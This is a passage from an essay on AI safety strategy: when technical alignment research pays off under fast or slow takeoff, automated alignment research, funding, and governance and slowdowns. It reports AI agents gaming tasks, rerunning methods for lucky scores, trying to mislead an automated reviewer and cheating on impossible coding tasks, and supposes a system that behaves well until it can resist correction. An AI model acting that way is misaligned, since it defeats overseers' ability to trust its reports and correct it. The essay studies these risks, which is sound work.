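Vinding also compares the two futures only on suffering. Someone who gives equal weight to happiness can agree with him and still think a human-led future far better, because it is more likely to contain much that is worth having. But if the aim is to reduce suffering and the two futures would contain almost equal amounts of it, even a hundredfold advantage in preventing takeovers during a fast takeoff would be worth little. An altruist with that aim could still do technical research, but would do better to look for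 ways to make AI systems less likely to cause extreme suffering, whether or not humans stay in control.

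## When technical research done now is useful

Preventing an AI takeover may be very valuable, but research done this year could still fail to help. It might address the wrong danger, or solve a problem that AI systems will solve quickly in a few years. Whether technical work done now makes alignment more likely therefore depends on timing and on which tasks people can leave to later researchers or AI systems.

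### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

The reason to wait is that distant dangers are hard to see clearly. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the main danger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

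There are four reasons to start early. Correcting a movement that is heading the wrong way helps more the sooner it happens (course setting). Training pays off for longer if people do it first (self-improvement). Early recruits bring in others, so an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work (growth). Some research has to happen in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next (serial depth). Ord was least sure about serial depth.

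He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics.

Ord was planning for a gap of 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of researchers, but his median date for transformative AI is now about twelve years away. Researchers' nearsightedness about future systems is less of a problem now that they can study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. But somebody else is probably more likely to do the work anyway, because AI companies fix some faults when customers complain and AI agents can now do some of the research. Ord's figure of "less than a tenth" may still be about right for a project that an agent could finish in 2028.

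Resources have less time to grow before takeoff. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 25 years but gains only 16% in five. A group of researchers that grows by 21% a year becomes 117 times as large in 25 years, but only 2.6 times as large in five. Similarly, if two years of study make someone 40% more productive, they increase that person's total output before takeoff only if takeoff is more than seven years away. Course setting keeps more of its value because there are now more resources to redirect. Persuading funders to move $50 million to projects that do 20% more good per dollar does as much good as raising another $10 million for the original projects.

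Some research has to be done in sequence, which may now be the best reason to start at once. Suppose a line of research needs eight experiments, each of which takes six months and builds on the one before. It will take four years no matter how many people work on it. If takeoff begins in 2031, the work has to start by 2027 to be finished beforehand. A three-month takeoff would end before one more experiment could be completed.

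### One chance or repeated correction

Some research makes sense mainly if people get only one chance to solve alignment. JP Addison's priorities for a fast takeoff included solving alignment as rigorously as possible, since a failed first attempt might also be the last. For a slow takeoff, he thought such rigour less necessary and expected the best technical work to shift from agent foundations (the theoretical study of goals and decision-making in idealised agents) towards neural networks like those in use today.

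A rough calculation shows how the number of attempts developers get affects what is worth doing. Suppose an alignment method has a 50% chance of working each time they try it. In 80% of cases, they would notice a failure in time to try again. In the other 20%, they would not, so the first attempt decides the outcome. The overall chance of success is 50% if developers get only one attempt and about 88% if they get up to five.

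If better theory raises the chance of success per attempt from 50% to 60%, it adds 10 percentage points when there is one attempt but fewer than 4 when there are five. If better tests cut the share of hidden failures from 20% to 10%, they add nothing when there is one attempt but nearly 5 points when there are five. Better theory is therefore more useful if people get one attempt, and better tests are slightly more useful if they get several.

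The speed of takeoff doesn't determine how many chances people get to get safety right. Before a fast takeoff, they might have years to practise on weaker models, but they couldn't practise on systems between human level and far beyond it. A slow takeoff could also give them only one chance, if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

The research that depends on takeoff being fast is therefore fairly narrow. It is mostly preparation for acting quickly, such as tests that run in hours instead of months, monitors that people already trust, and a plan for which safety problems to give AI researchers first. Most work on finding hidden goals or understanding what happens inside a neural network would be useful whether takeoff is fast or slow.

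### Byrnes's case for alignment research at either speed

Byrnes gives two reasons in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* for making alignment research a top priority whether takeoff is fast or slow. He does alignment research himself and mentions this as a conflict of interest.

One reason to do technical research early is that people were pursuing about a dozen different research programmes that might lead to human-level AI. Alignment researchers could work out which was safest and persuade others to favour it, but only if they did so early. Once somebody had published the code for something close to human-level AI, nobody could stop others from using and improving it. If no approach turned out to be safe, a worldwide ban would also have to come before that point.

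This reason was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Most leading systems use one broad design and companies have invested enormous sums in it, so finding that another approach was safer would have much less effect. It could still influence what people build next.

Byrnes's other reason, that people can have faulty software in front of them for years without knowing how to fix it, has held up better. He thinks people could wait until the problem arose if takeoff lasted a hundred years. Ten years might be enough if somebody immediately found a simple, cheap solution that everyone could understand, but he thinks it's much more likely that people would need to have started beforehand.

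Addison objected that the technical problem should get easier if people have more than one chance, while problems caused by competition get harder. Byrnes agreed, though he preferred "less hard" to "easier". If slow takeoff makes alignment less hard and competition more dangerous, an additional person may do more good by working on competition, though alignment research remains valuable. Byrnes accepts that there is other work to do in a slow takeoff, but he does not compare the value of adding one person to each field.

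### How much transfer reduces the choice

The more useful research aimed at one speed is at the other, the less the choice between them matters. To see how much less, let a be the expected value of research aimed at fast takeoff if it is useless in a slow one, and b the value of research aimed at slow takeoff if it is useless in a fast one. If research keeps a share t of its usefulness in the other scenario, the advantage of aiming at fast takeoff is

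(a + t·b) / (b + t·a)

The 2.5-fold and 25-fold advantages that came from crowding then shrink as follows.

| Usefulness kept in the other scenario | Advantage that starts at 2.5 | Advantage that starts at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Aiming at fast takeoff is at most 1/t times as good as aiming at slow takeoff, where t is the fraction of its usefulness that research keeps. If research keeps half its usefulness, the limit is 2, however neglected fast takeoff is. If it keeps 80%, the limit is 1.25, and a researcher's own skills could easily matter more than that.

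Transfer also makes technical safety research more valuable, although it weakens the case for aiming that research at fast takeoff. In the 2.5-fold case, research fully useful at both speeds is worth 40% more than research that helps only in a fast takeoff.

### Automated research on problems with a score

Much of the technical research people do now may not matter if AI systems can do it later at far lower cost. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train faults out of other models.

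They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
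- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, trying them on a small model and sharing results. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use the test questions. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

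Each method's score was how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's result from 60% to 80% on a test closed half the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and making no progress on one of them meant a score of zero overall. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging, though takeoff would bring much bigger changes.

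For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same tests. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

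The agents had an advantage because they could see how each method scored and try again, while the researchers got a single attempt. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, and a trial run might well have revealed why. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic.

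In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults together in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of this work, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. People would also need to use weaker models to align stronger ones during takeoff, although the gap in capability might be much wider if takeoff were fast.

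### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of access to AI models and separate funds for computing. The original papers' authors then marked the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

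The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They spent less than half their budget for AI models. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

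Two papers are a very small sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Newer models may also do better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with some of them, including Claude Opus 5. However, an OpenAI model running on different software was given one of the two tasks and failed in nearly all the same ways.

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the different results probably come more from the tasks than from the model. The agents searched very effectively when people had already defined success, but did badly when they had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question.

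### What people still need to do before takeoff

AI will probably outpace most of today's human work on problems where progress can be scored reliably. If ten thousand AI researchers did 2,500 researcher-years of work in three months, a year of earlier human work on the same kind of problem would save them less than an hour. Someone who expects such a workforce to exist and be trustworthy has little reason to spend 2027 making a model less sycophantic, unless today's users need the improvement.

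The difficult part of using AI to do alignment research is trusting its work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next could go disastrously wrong even if no AI deliberately sabotages the research. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful system is aligned by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, which people often misjudge.

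Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors too, but expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to catch. Rewarding an agent for work that people approve of won't remove the mistakes that people don't notice. An agent may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

AIs that do research may share blind spots if they were trained the same way. Suppose ten safety tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it in about one in ten million cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all fail, all ten will miss it in about one in twenty cases. Someone who checked the ten test reports one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

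Chen and colleagues took precautions against this sort of error. Agents had to describe each method in writing before seeing its results, and the operating system kept one test hidden from them. The researchers still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun a method hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the reviewer that approved their code and the final check for cheating, so all three may have missed the same things. Cheating seems to become more common as tasks get harder. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a slightly older Claude model tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

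Reading AI researchers' output won't be enough to check it. If ten thousand AI researchers each produced one paper a week, 600 human researchers would each have to check about 17 a week. People need ways to check work that take much less effort than doing it, and they need to try those methods now, before takeoff, on research whose flaws they can still find for themselves.

### Leaving unfinished research to AI

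*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends research that humans have no hope of finishing in time, on the grounds that AIs could take it over. If people have at least worked out what the problem is and which approaches look promising, they can tell an AI what to pursue instead of relying on its judgement. The argument applies mostly to theoretical work such as agent foundations.

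One commenter objected that AI companies control most of the computing power, so an agenda that their leaders don't respect may never get any. Another replied that researchers elsewhere could use the same models as long as at least one company sold access to them. Companies sell such access today, but in a fast takeoff they might keep their best models to themselves. A third commenter guessed that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten, and warned that a mistaken agenda could send AI researchers in the wrong direction.

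Evidence from Chen and colleagues counts against this argument. They started 30 runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and 30 without, and the two groups did about equally well. However, those runs were on problems with a score, where agents need the least guidance. In the open-ended study, the agents had reasonable ideas of their own but lacked a sense of what a good answer would be. An unfinished agenda may therefore help most if it explains how to recognise a solution, and writing that explanation is a better use of a researcher's remaining time than listing more approaches.

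### Researchers and money

The value of another researcher or dollar depends on how many there already are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from its author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. The technical side was growing by about 21% a year.

These figures are partly guesswork, based on staff pages and published research. A commenter noted that the author had revised earlier figures upwards, and calculated that the true number might be 1.5 to 2 times the current count. Another, who remembered the field in 2015, thought that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI at the time. The technical side has therefore grown about 20-fold in a decade, slightly more than the 15-fold growth assumed in the earlier discussion of how neglected fast takeoff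 is.

Funding has grown much faster than staff. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers AI safety more broadly, gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and they exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

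If returns are logarithmic, a threefold rise in funding means an extra dollar does about a third as much good as it did a year earlier. With 21% growth in staff, an extra researcher does about 83% as much good. The real gap is probably wider, because a person who can use the money well becomes more valuable when funding grows faster than staff.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but can't find enough people to choose and create projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It is a job advertisement, so it may exaggerate how much difference one person would make. But even if the new grantmaker made that money only 10% more effective, that would be worth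 $3 million in donations.

An experienced person who can lead a research group or judge other people's projects probably adds much more than another small donor, but a newcomer who takes a job that an equally good applicant would have filled adds very little. Money could become more valuable again if funders can pay for AI agents that do open-ended research well.

### Speeding up AI and false assurance

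Safety research can also do harm by making AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, came partly from alignment research and helped make chatbots commercially successful. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the work by Chen and colleagues as an early look at AI systems training other AI systems. Someone could give the same agents a test of programming ability instead of a test for deception.

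In that case the extra danger seems small, because several groups had already built agents that automatically improve AI training or software. But the general worry that safety research could bring takeoff forward is reasonable. As a rough calculation, suppose another year of work by 600 equally productive safety researchers would cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point. If one of them also made takeoff happen more than about 15 hours sooner, the lost preparation time would outweigh that researcher's contribution for the year.

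Most safety researchers probably stay well below this limit. Even if one of them advanced AI as much as a typical member of a 10,000-person capabilities workforce, takeoff would come less than an hour sooner. The exceptions are the few whose discoveries make AI much more useful or profitable. They have good reason to consider keeping some results private, although other developers then can't use those results for safety.

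False assurance is harder to dismiss, because a test that makes one developer safer can make another more dangerous. Suppose a fifth of new models are dangerous and a test catches 80% of those. A developer that would have released every model without the test now releases a dangerous one 4% of the time instead of 20%. But a cautious developer that would have released nothing now releases the models that pass, so its rate rises from 0% to 4%.

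If undetected errors in the research mean the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, both developers release a dangerous model 14% of the time but believe the figure is 4%. The first developer is still safer than it was without the test, but the second has taken a much larger risk than it realised. In a fast takeoff, developers in a close race would probably behave more like the first, so even a flawed test could help. False assurance is more dangerous in a slow takeoff, when a developer would have time to wait.

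These harms could make particular projects counterproductive, but they don't seem large enough to cancel out the field's benefits. The 70% used in the opening arithmetic is therefore a reasonable, and perhaps low, probability that technical work done now makes alignment more likely.

Researchers can also measure some of the risk that a safety test gives false assurance. They can train hidden faults into a set of weak models and count how many the test finds. If it finds only six out of twenty, passing it would not justify releasing a powerful model. A better result would be only partly reassuring, since planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves.

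## Other ways to influence an AI future

Technical safety research probably does some good, but the case for prioritising it also depends on no other use of the same effort doing better. The main alternatives are regulating or slowing AI development, improving the values and institutions of the society that builds AI, and saving money and recruiting people for later. Vinding suspects that people overlook these alternatives because they assume that influencing an AI future means working on something close to today's AI.

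### Governing AI and slowing it down

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe how developers in a race spend less on safety research, won't delay to install and test a way of controlling the system, and avoid safety methods that use a lot of computing power. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the reason to do this. Rules could also guard against coups and other dangers that would remain even if AI were aligned.

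During 2026 this idea spread from academic papers to the AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

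Their employers soon went further. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on a Saturday in September. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the company's defences against theft. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the state of the art before using it to research how to make later models more capable.

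The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI also said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost".

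None of this slowed AI very much. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, shortly before Amodei's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay.

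The staff Anthropic moved to safety-related work may matter more than its six-week pause in pretraining. Dozens of engineers had already left capabilities work for safety, monitoring, safeguards and compliance, and more than 100 others were following. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) counted this among several costly steps that had not made the headlines. If 100 of these people did technical safety research, they would add about a sixth to the roughly 600 who were doing it in 2025.

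Outsiders can't check most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it starts. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the filing for its stock-market listing. The article accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when the delay has achieved its purpose.

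Amodei himself doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. He proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a power to hold back models that outgrow their safeguards. The blogger Zvi welcomed most of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubted that it would constrain companies much. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and evaluators already inside companies were getting less access than promised, partly because the companies had secrets to protect.

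In December 2026 the five parts were still only proposals. Most American regulation of AI was coming from the states, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the American account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That agreement is useful, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

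### What a speed limit could do in a fast takeoff

The 14-day wait could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, though it makes little difference at present. Suppose takeoff consists of ten models, each of which helps to build the next. If each takes six months, the ten take five years, and a 14-day wait between models adds only about four months. If each takes a week, the ten take ten weeks, and the same wait extends takeoff to 28 weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. That would extend the ten weeks to between 20 and 29 months, making a fast takeoff fairly slow.

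A rule of this kind therefore places little burden on developers while progress is slow and restrains them most when it is fast. But Anthropic's version exempts safety research, and the company decides for itself what counts. A wait after each new model also doesn't restrain improvements that come from new tools and memory rather than a new model.

Competition with China limits how long the waits can be. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies kept finished models unreleased for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would wait about that much longer to learn from them, so the gap might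 hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. This seems right for delays of a few months, but nine 60-day waits would take about 18 months, which is longer than even the larger estimate of the US lead. Slowing a ten-week takeoff to two years would probably require China to wait as well, or to have too few chips to take advantage of the delay.

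Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. By November 2026, this concern had led three lawyers, Seul, Kully and Serafino, to write *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

The chief weakness of governance in a fast takeoff is that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A legislature that started drafting a law when takeoff began would not finish before takeoff ended, but an official who already had the power to stop a training run could use it the same day. This is a good reason to create such powers early. It also means that the tools the employees requested would be more useful in a fast takeoff than a slowdown of a few weeks today.

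### Whether to slow down now or later

Some people think that slowing AI now would make a fast takeoff more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay from 2023, reconstructs this argument from statements by OpenAI, although its writers don't fully accept it themselves. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

The argument combines the familiar claim that a slow takeoff is safer with the claim that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. Only a few companies are at the front now, so they can coordinate more easily than a larger number could later. An early start also reduces the risk of an overhang, a stock of chips or money that developers have built up but not yet used. If a government banned large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, developers could use all those chips at once when the ban ended,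 and AI might leap ahead. The final claim is that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves and politicians tend to act only when they can see a problem.

One commenter on the essay guessed that a six-month pause today would mean losing about three months during takeoff. If so, a pause does harm if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If both were right, a six-month pause would gain six months of ordinary research and lose the equivalent of thirty.

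The exchange rate is the weak point because it depends on how fast unused chips and ideas pile up during a pause, which nobody has measured. A limit on buying chips would leave a much smaller overhang than a limit on using them. Coordination also looks harder than it did in 2023, when the essay could describe the leading labs as all Western. Chinese developers are now six to seven months behind, so the period when coordination was easy may already be over.

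A third commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Someone else replied with an example in which two worlds are equally likely. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so racing ahead cuts the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so racing ahead raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is then 25% with racing and 3% without it. Almost all of that difference comes from the assumed 45-point gain in the second world. If racing instead cut the chance from 20% to 5% in the first world and raised it from 40% to 50% in the second, it would do slightly worse on average, at 27.5% against 30%.

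Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar view about timing for different reasons. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, many of whom will die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. On many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it to full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who give great weight to future generations should probably want a longer pause than he does, since they care less about a few years of delay and more about avoiding a catastrophe. They could still agree that the pause should come late. In a fast takeoff, though, the right moment to pause might last only a few weeks. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

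### Improving values and institutions

Jacy Reese Anthis, who studies how people extend moral concern to others, has argued that extending it more widely, to groups such as animals and artificial minds, should take priority over AI alignment. Aligned AI would serve whatever values its controllers hold, even if they are indifferent to digital workers.

In Forethought's estimates for 2027, Will's figures imply that one extra percentage point on the chance that people with good enough values hold power would raise the value of the future by about 6%. An extra point on the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power would raise it by only about 1%. Mia is more hopeful about people's values, so on her figures an extra point on the chance that people with good enough values hold power would add less than 2%.

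However, changing values usually takes a long time. Suppose 20% of the public think that artificial minds deserve protection, and the share grows by two percentage points a year. It would reach half after 15 years, but if takeoff begins in five years, it will have reached only 30%. This gain may make little difference if a fast takeoff leaves a handful of executives or officials in charge, because they aren't a random sample of the public. Advocates who expect a fast takeoff would do better to talk to the people who decide how AI systems should behave, or to get one modest protection into law, than to campaign among the whole population.

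People also disagree about values, so efforts to promote them can cancel out. If one group spends $10 million to persuade the public that AI systems can suffer, and a group of employers spends $10 million on the opposite message, the two campaigns may have little net effect. Helping people reason better and correct their mistakes is less prone to this problem, since groups with very different aims can all want it.

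Vinding recommends that more people work on improving the context in which AI appears, including institutions, diplomatic relations, and collective knowledge and wisdom. He counts this broader work among the most promising ways to influence an AI future at present. Part of its appeal is that it would be useful whether power ends up concentrated or dispersed, and whichever danger turns out to be the worst.

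Institutions that take a long time to build can still be quick enough to use in a fast takeoff. Diplomats may need months to negotiate an incident hotline, such as the one the United States agreed with China in 2026, but a president could use it within minutes of a dangerous event. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that governments should put more effort into the coordination problems they already have, partly to practise for harder ones.

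Broad work is a very crowded field, though. Governments, universities, churches and charities have been trying to make people wiser and institutions better for centuries. If they spend $100 billion a year on this (an invented figure) and funders spend $1 billion on technical AI safety, then under logarithmic returns an extra dollar does as much good in the larger field only if a given percentage increase in spending does a hundred times as much good there as in the smaller one. That is possible, since good institutions help with almost everything. But the crowding is a good reason to prefer neglected parts of the problem, such as legal protection for digital minds or a hotline for AI accidents, to a general effort to improve democracy.

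### Saving money and building a movement

Vinding also suggests that altruists might keep their resources flexible. They could invest their money, build a movement of people who share their aims, and act later, when they know more and have better opportunities.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model to find out how fast funders should spend. It imagines a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants the best chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can spend on research (R) or on influence over AI developers (I), and whatever is left (M) earns a return at rate r:

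dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

Here x_R and x_I are the yearly spending on research and on influence. Research then grows according to

dR/dt = x_R^η · R^α + λ·R

The exponent η describes diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer set it at 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as much new research. The exponent α allows past research to make new research cheaper or more expensive, and they set it at zero because they couldn't tell which effect was larger. A slightly negative λ makes old research gradually less useful. The equation for influence is similar, except that influence fades much faster, losing half its strength in under three years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. So funders have a reason to buy influence early, while it is cheap, but also to wait, so that less of it has faded by the time it is needed.

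Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation improves, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The model averages this chance over all the years in which AGI might arrive, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. It recommends roughly these rates of spending during the 2020s, as shares of the fund per year (ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure):

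| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The community was spending at most 3% a year at the time, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that it was probably saving too much. The best spending rates are lowest when the problem is hard and AGI is far off, because extra spending then achieves little at first and the funder has time to save until it can afford to spend at a level where extra money achieves more. In most cases the best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest, so a moderate mistake about timing would not be disastrous.

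The model has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes only that long. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is close. Its author says the model is wrong, though perhaps not in the ways that matter. Together, the two models support spending faster when AGI is near much better than they support any particular rate.

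Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder can't delay AGI, so their model can't show what slowing development would be worth. They give little weight to research by anyone else, which becomes a serious omission as governments and companies spend more. They also treat savings as safe, but more than half of the $32.3 billion they attributed to effective altruism belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of publication.

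Savings buy less research in a fast takeoff because there is little time to spend them. If past research neither loses value nor affects the cost of new research, a budget B spent evenly over T years produces B^0.3 × T^0.7 units of research. Spending the same budget over four years produces about seven times as much research as spending it in three months. This could change if AIs that can do research were trustworthy and for sale, because a funder could then hire thousands of them at once.

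Savings also do more good with advance warning. When Cook and Corlouer let the funder in their model learn that AGI was six months away and spend a tenth of its money in that time, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it rose by 56%. Perhaps surprisingly, the possibility of a warning also made it worth spending more beforehand. A real funder would need to decide in advance what counts as a warning and whom to pay when it comes.

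Building a movement is an alternative to saving money for later. People who have already learned the subject can start work on the first day of a takeoff, while donors must first find someone able to use their money. But training takes years, and members may lose interest or come to want something else. Movement building works best when takeoff is far away, even if it will be fast once it starts.

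### The next unit, the whole portfolio and one person's choice

"Best" can refer to where the next unit of effort should go, what should get the largest share of a community's effort, or what one person should do, and the answer can be different for each.

Suppose a community has 90 people doing technical research and 10 working on governance. Returns are logarithmic in both fields, and a given percentage increase in technical research does three times as much good as the same increase in governance. The best division of these 100 people is then 75 in technical research and 25 in governance. Although technical research should have the larger share, the next person of average ability should work on governance, where they would do 1/10, or 0.1, units of good, compared with 3/90, or about 0.03, in technical research. A gifted programmer who would be five times as productive as average in technical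 research, but only average in governance, should still choose technical research, where they would do about 0.17 units of good.

The answers also depend on how many people already do each kind of work. With the 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, and the same three-to-one ratio, an average newcomer would do 2.5 times as much good in technical research. Non-technical work would be the better choice only if the ratio were below 1.2.

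This calculation treats the two fields as separate, but they probably aren't. A reliable safety test and a law requiring its use each do little good without the other. Cook and Corlouer found that the best division of money depended heavily on how well research and influence could replace each other. When research could fully replace influence, nearly all the money went to research, because it was cheaper. When neither could replace the other, the funder had to spend quickly on influence, which was in shorter supply. Under their standard assumptions, the funder split the money about evenly.

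A community can also prepare for several futures at once, which one person usually can't do well. Forethought thinks detailed plans for using existing safety methods are most valuable on short timelines, while building up AI safety research in China is more valuable on long ones, partly because it will take so long. A community should probably have people working on each, but each person needn't do both.

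An individual's skills can easily matter more than a modest difference between fields. A competition lawyer who could work out how AI companies may legally agree to slow down would probably waste that ability in a laboratory, and someone with a rare talent for finding errors in AI systems might be equally wasted on a parliamentary committee.

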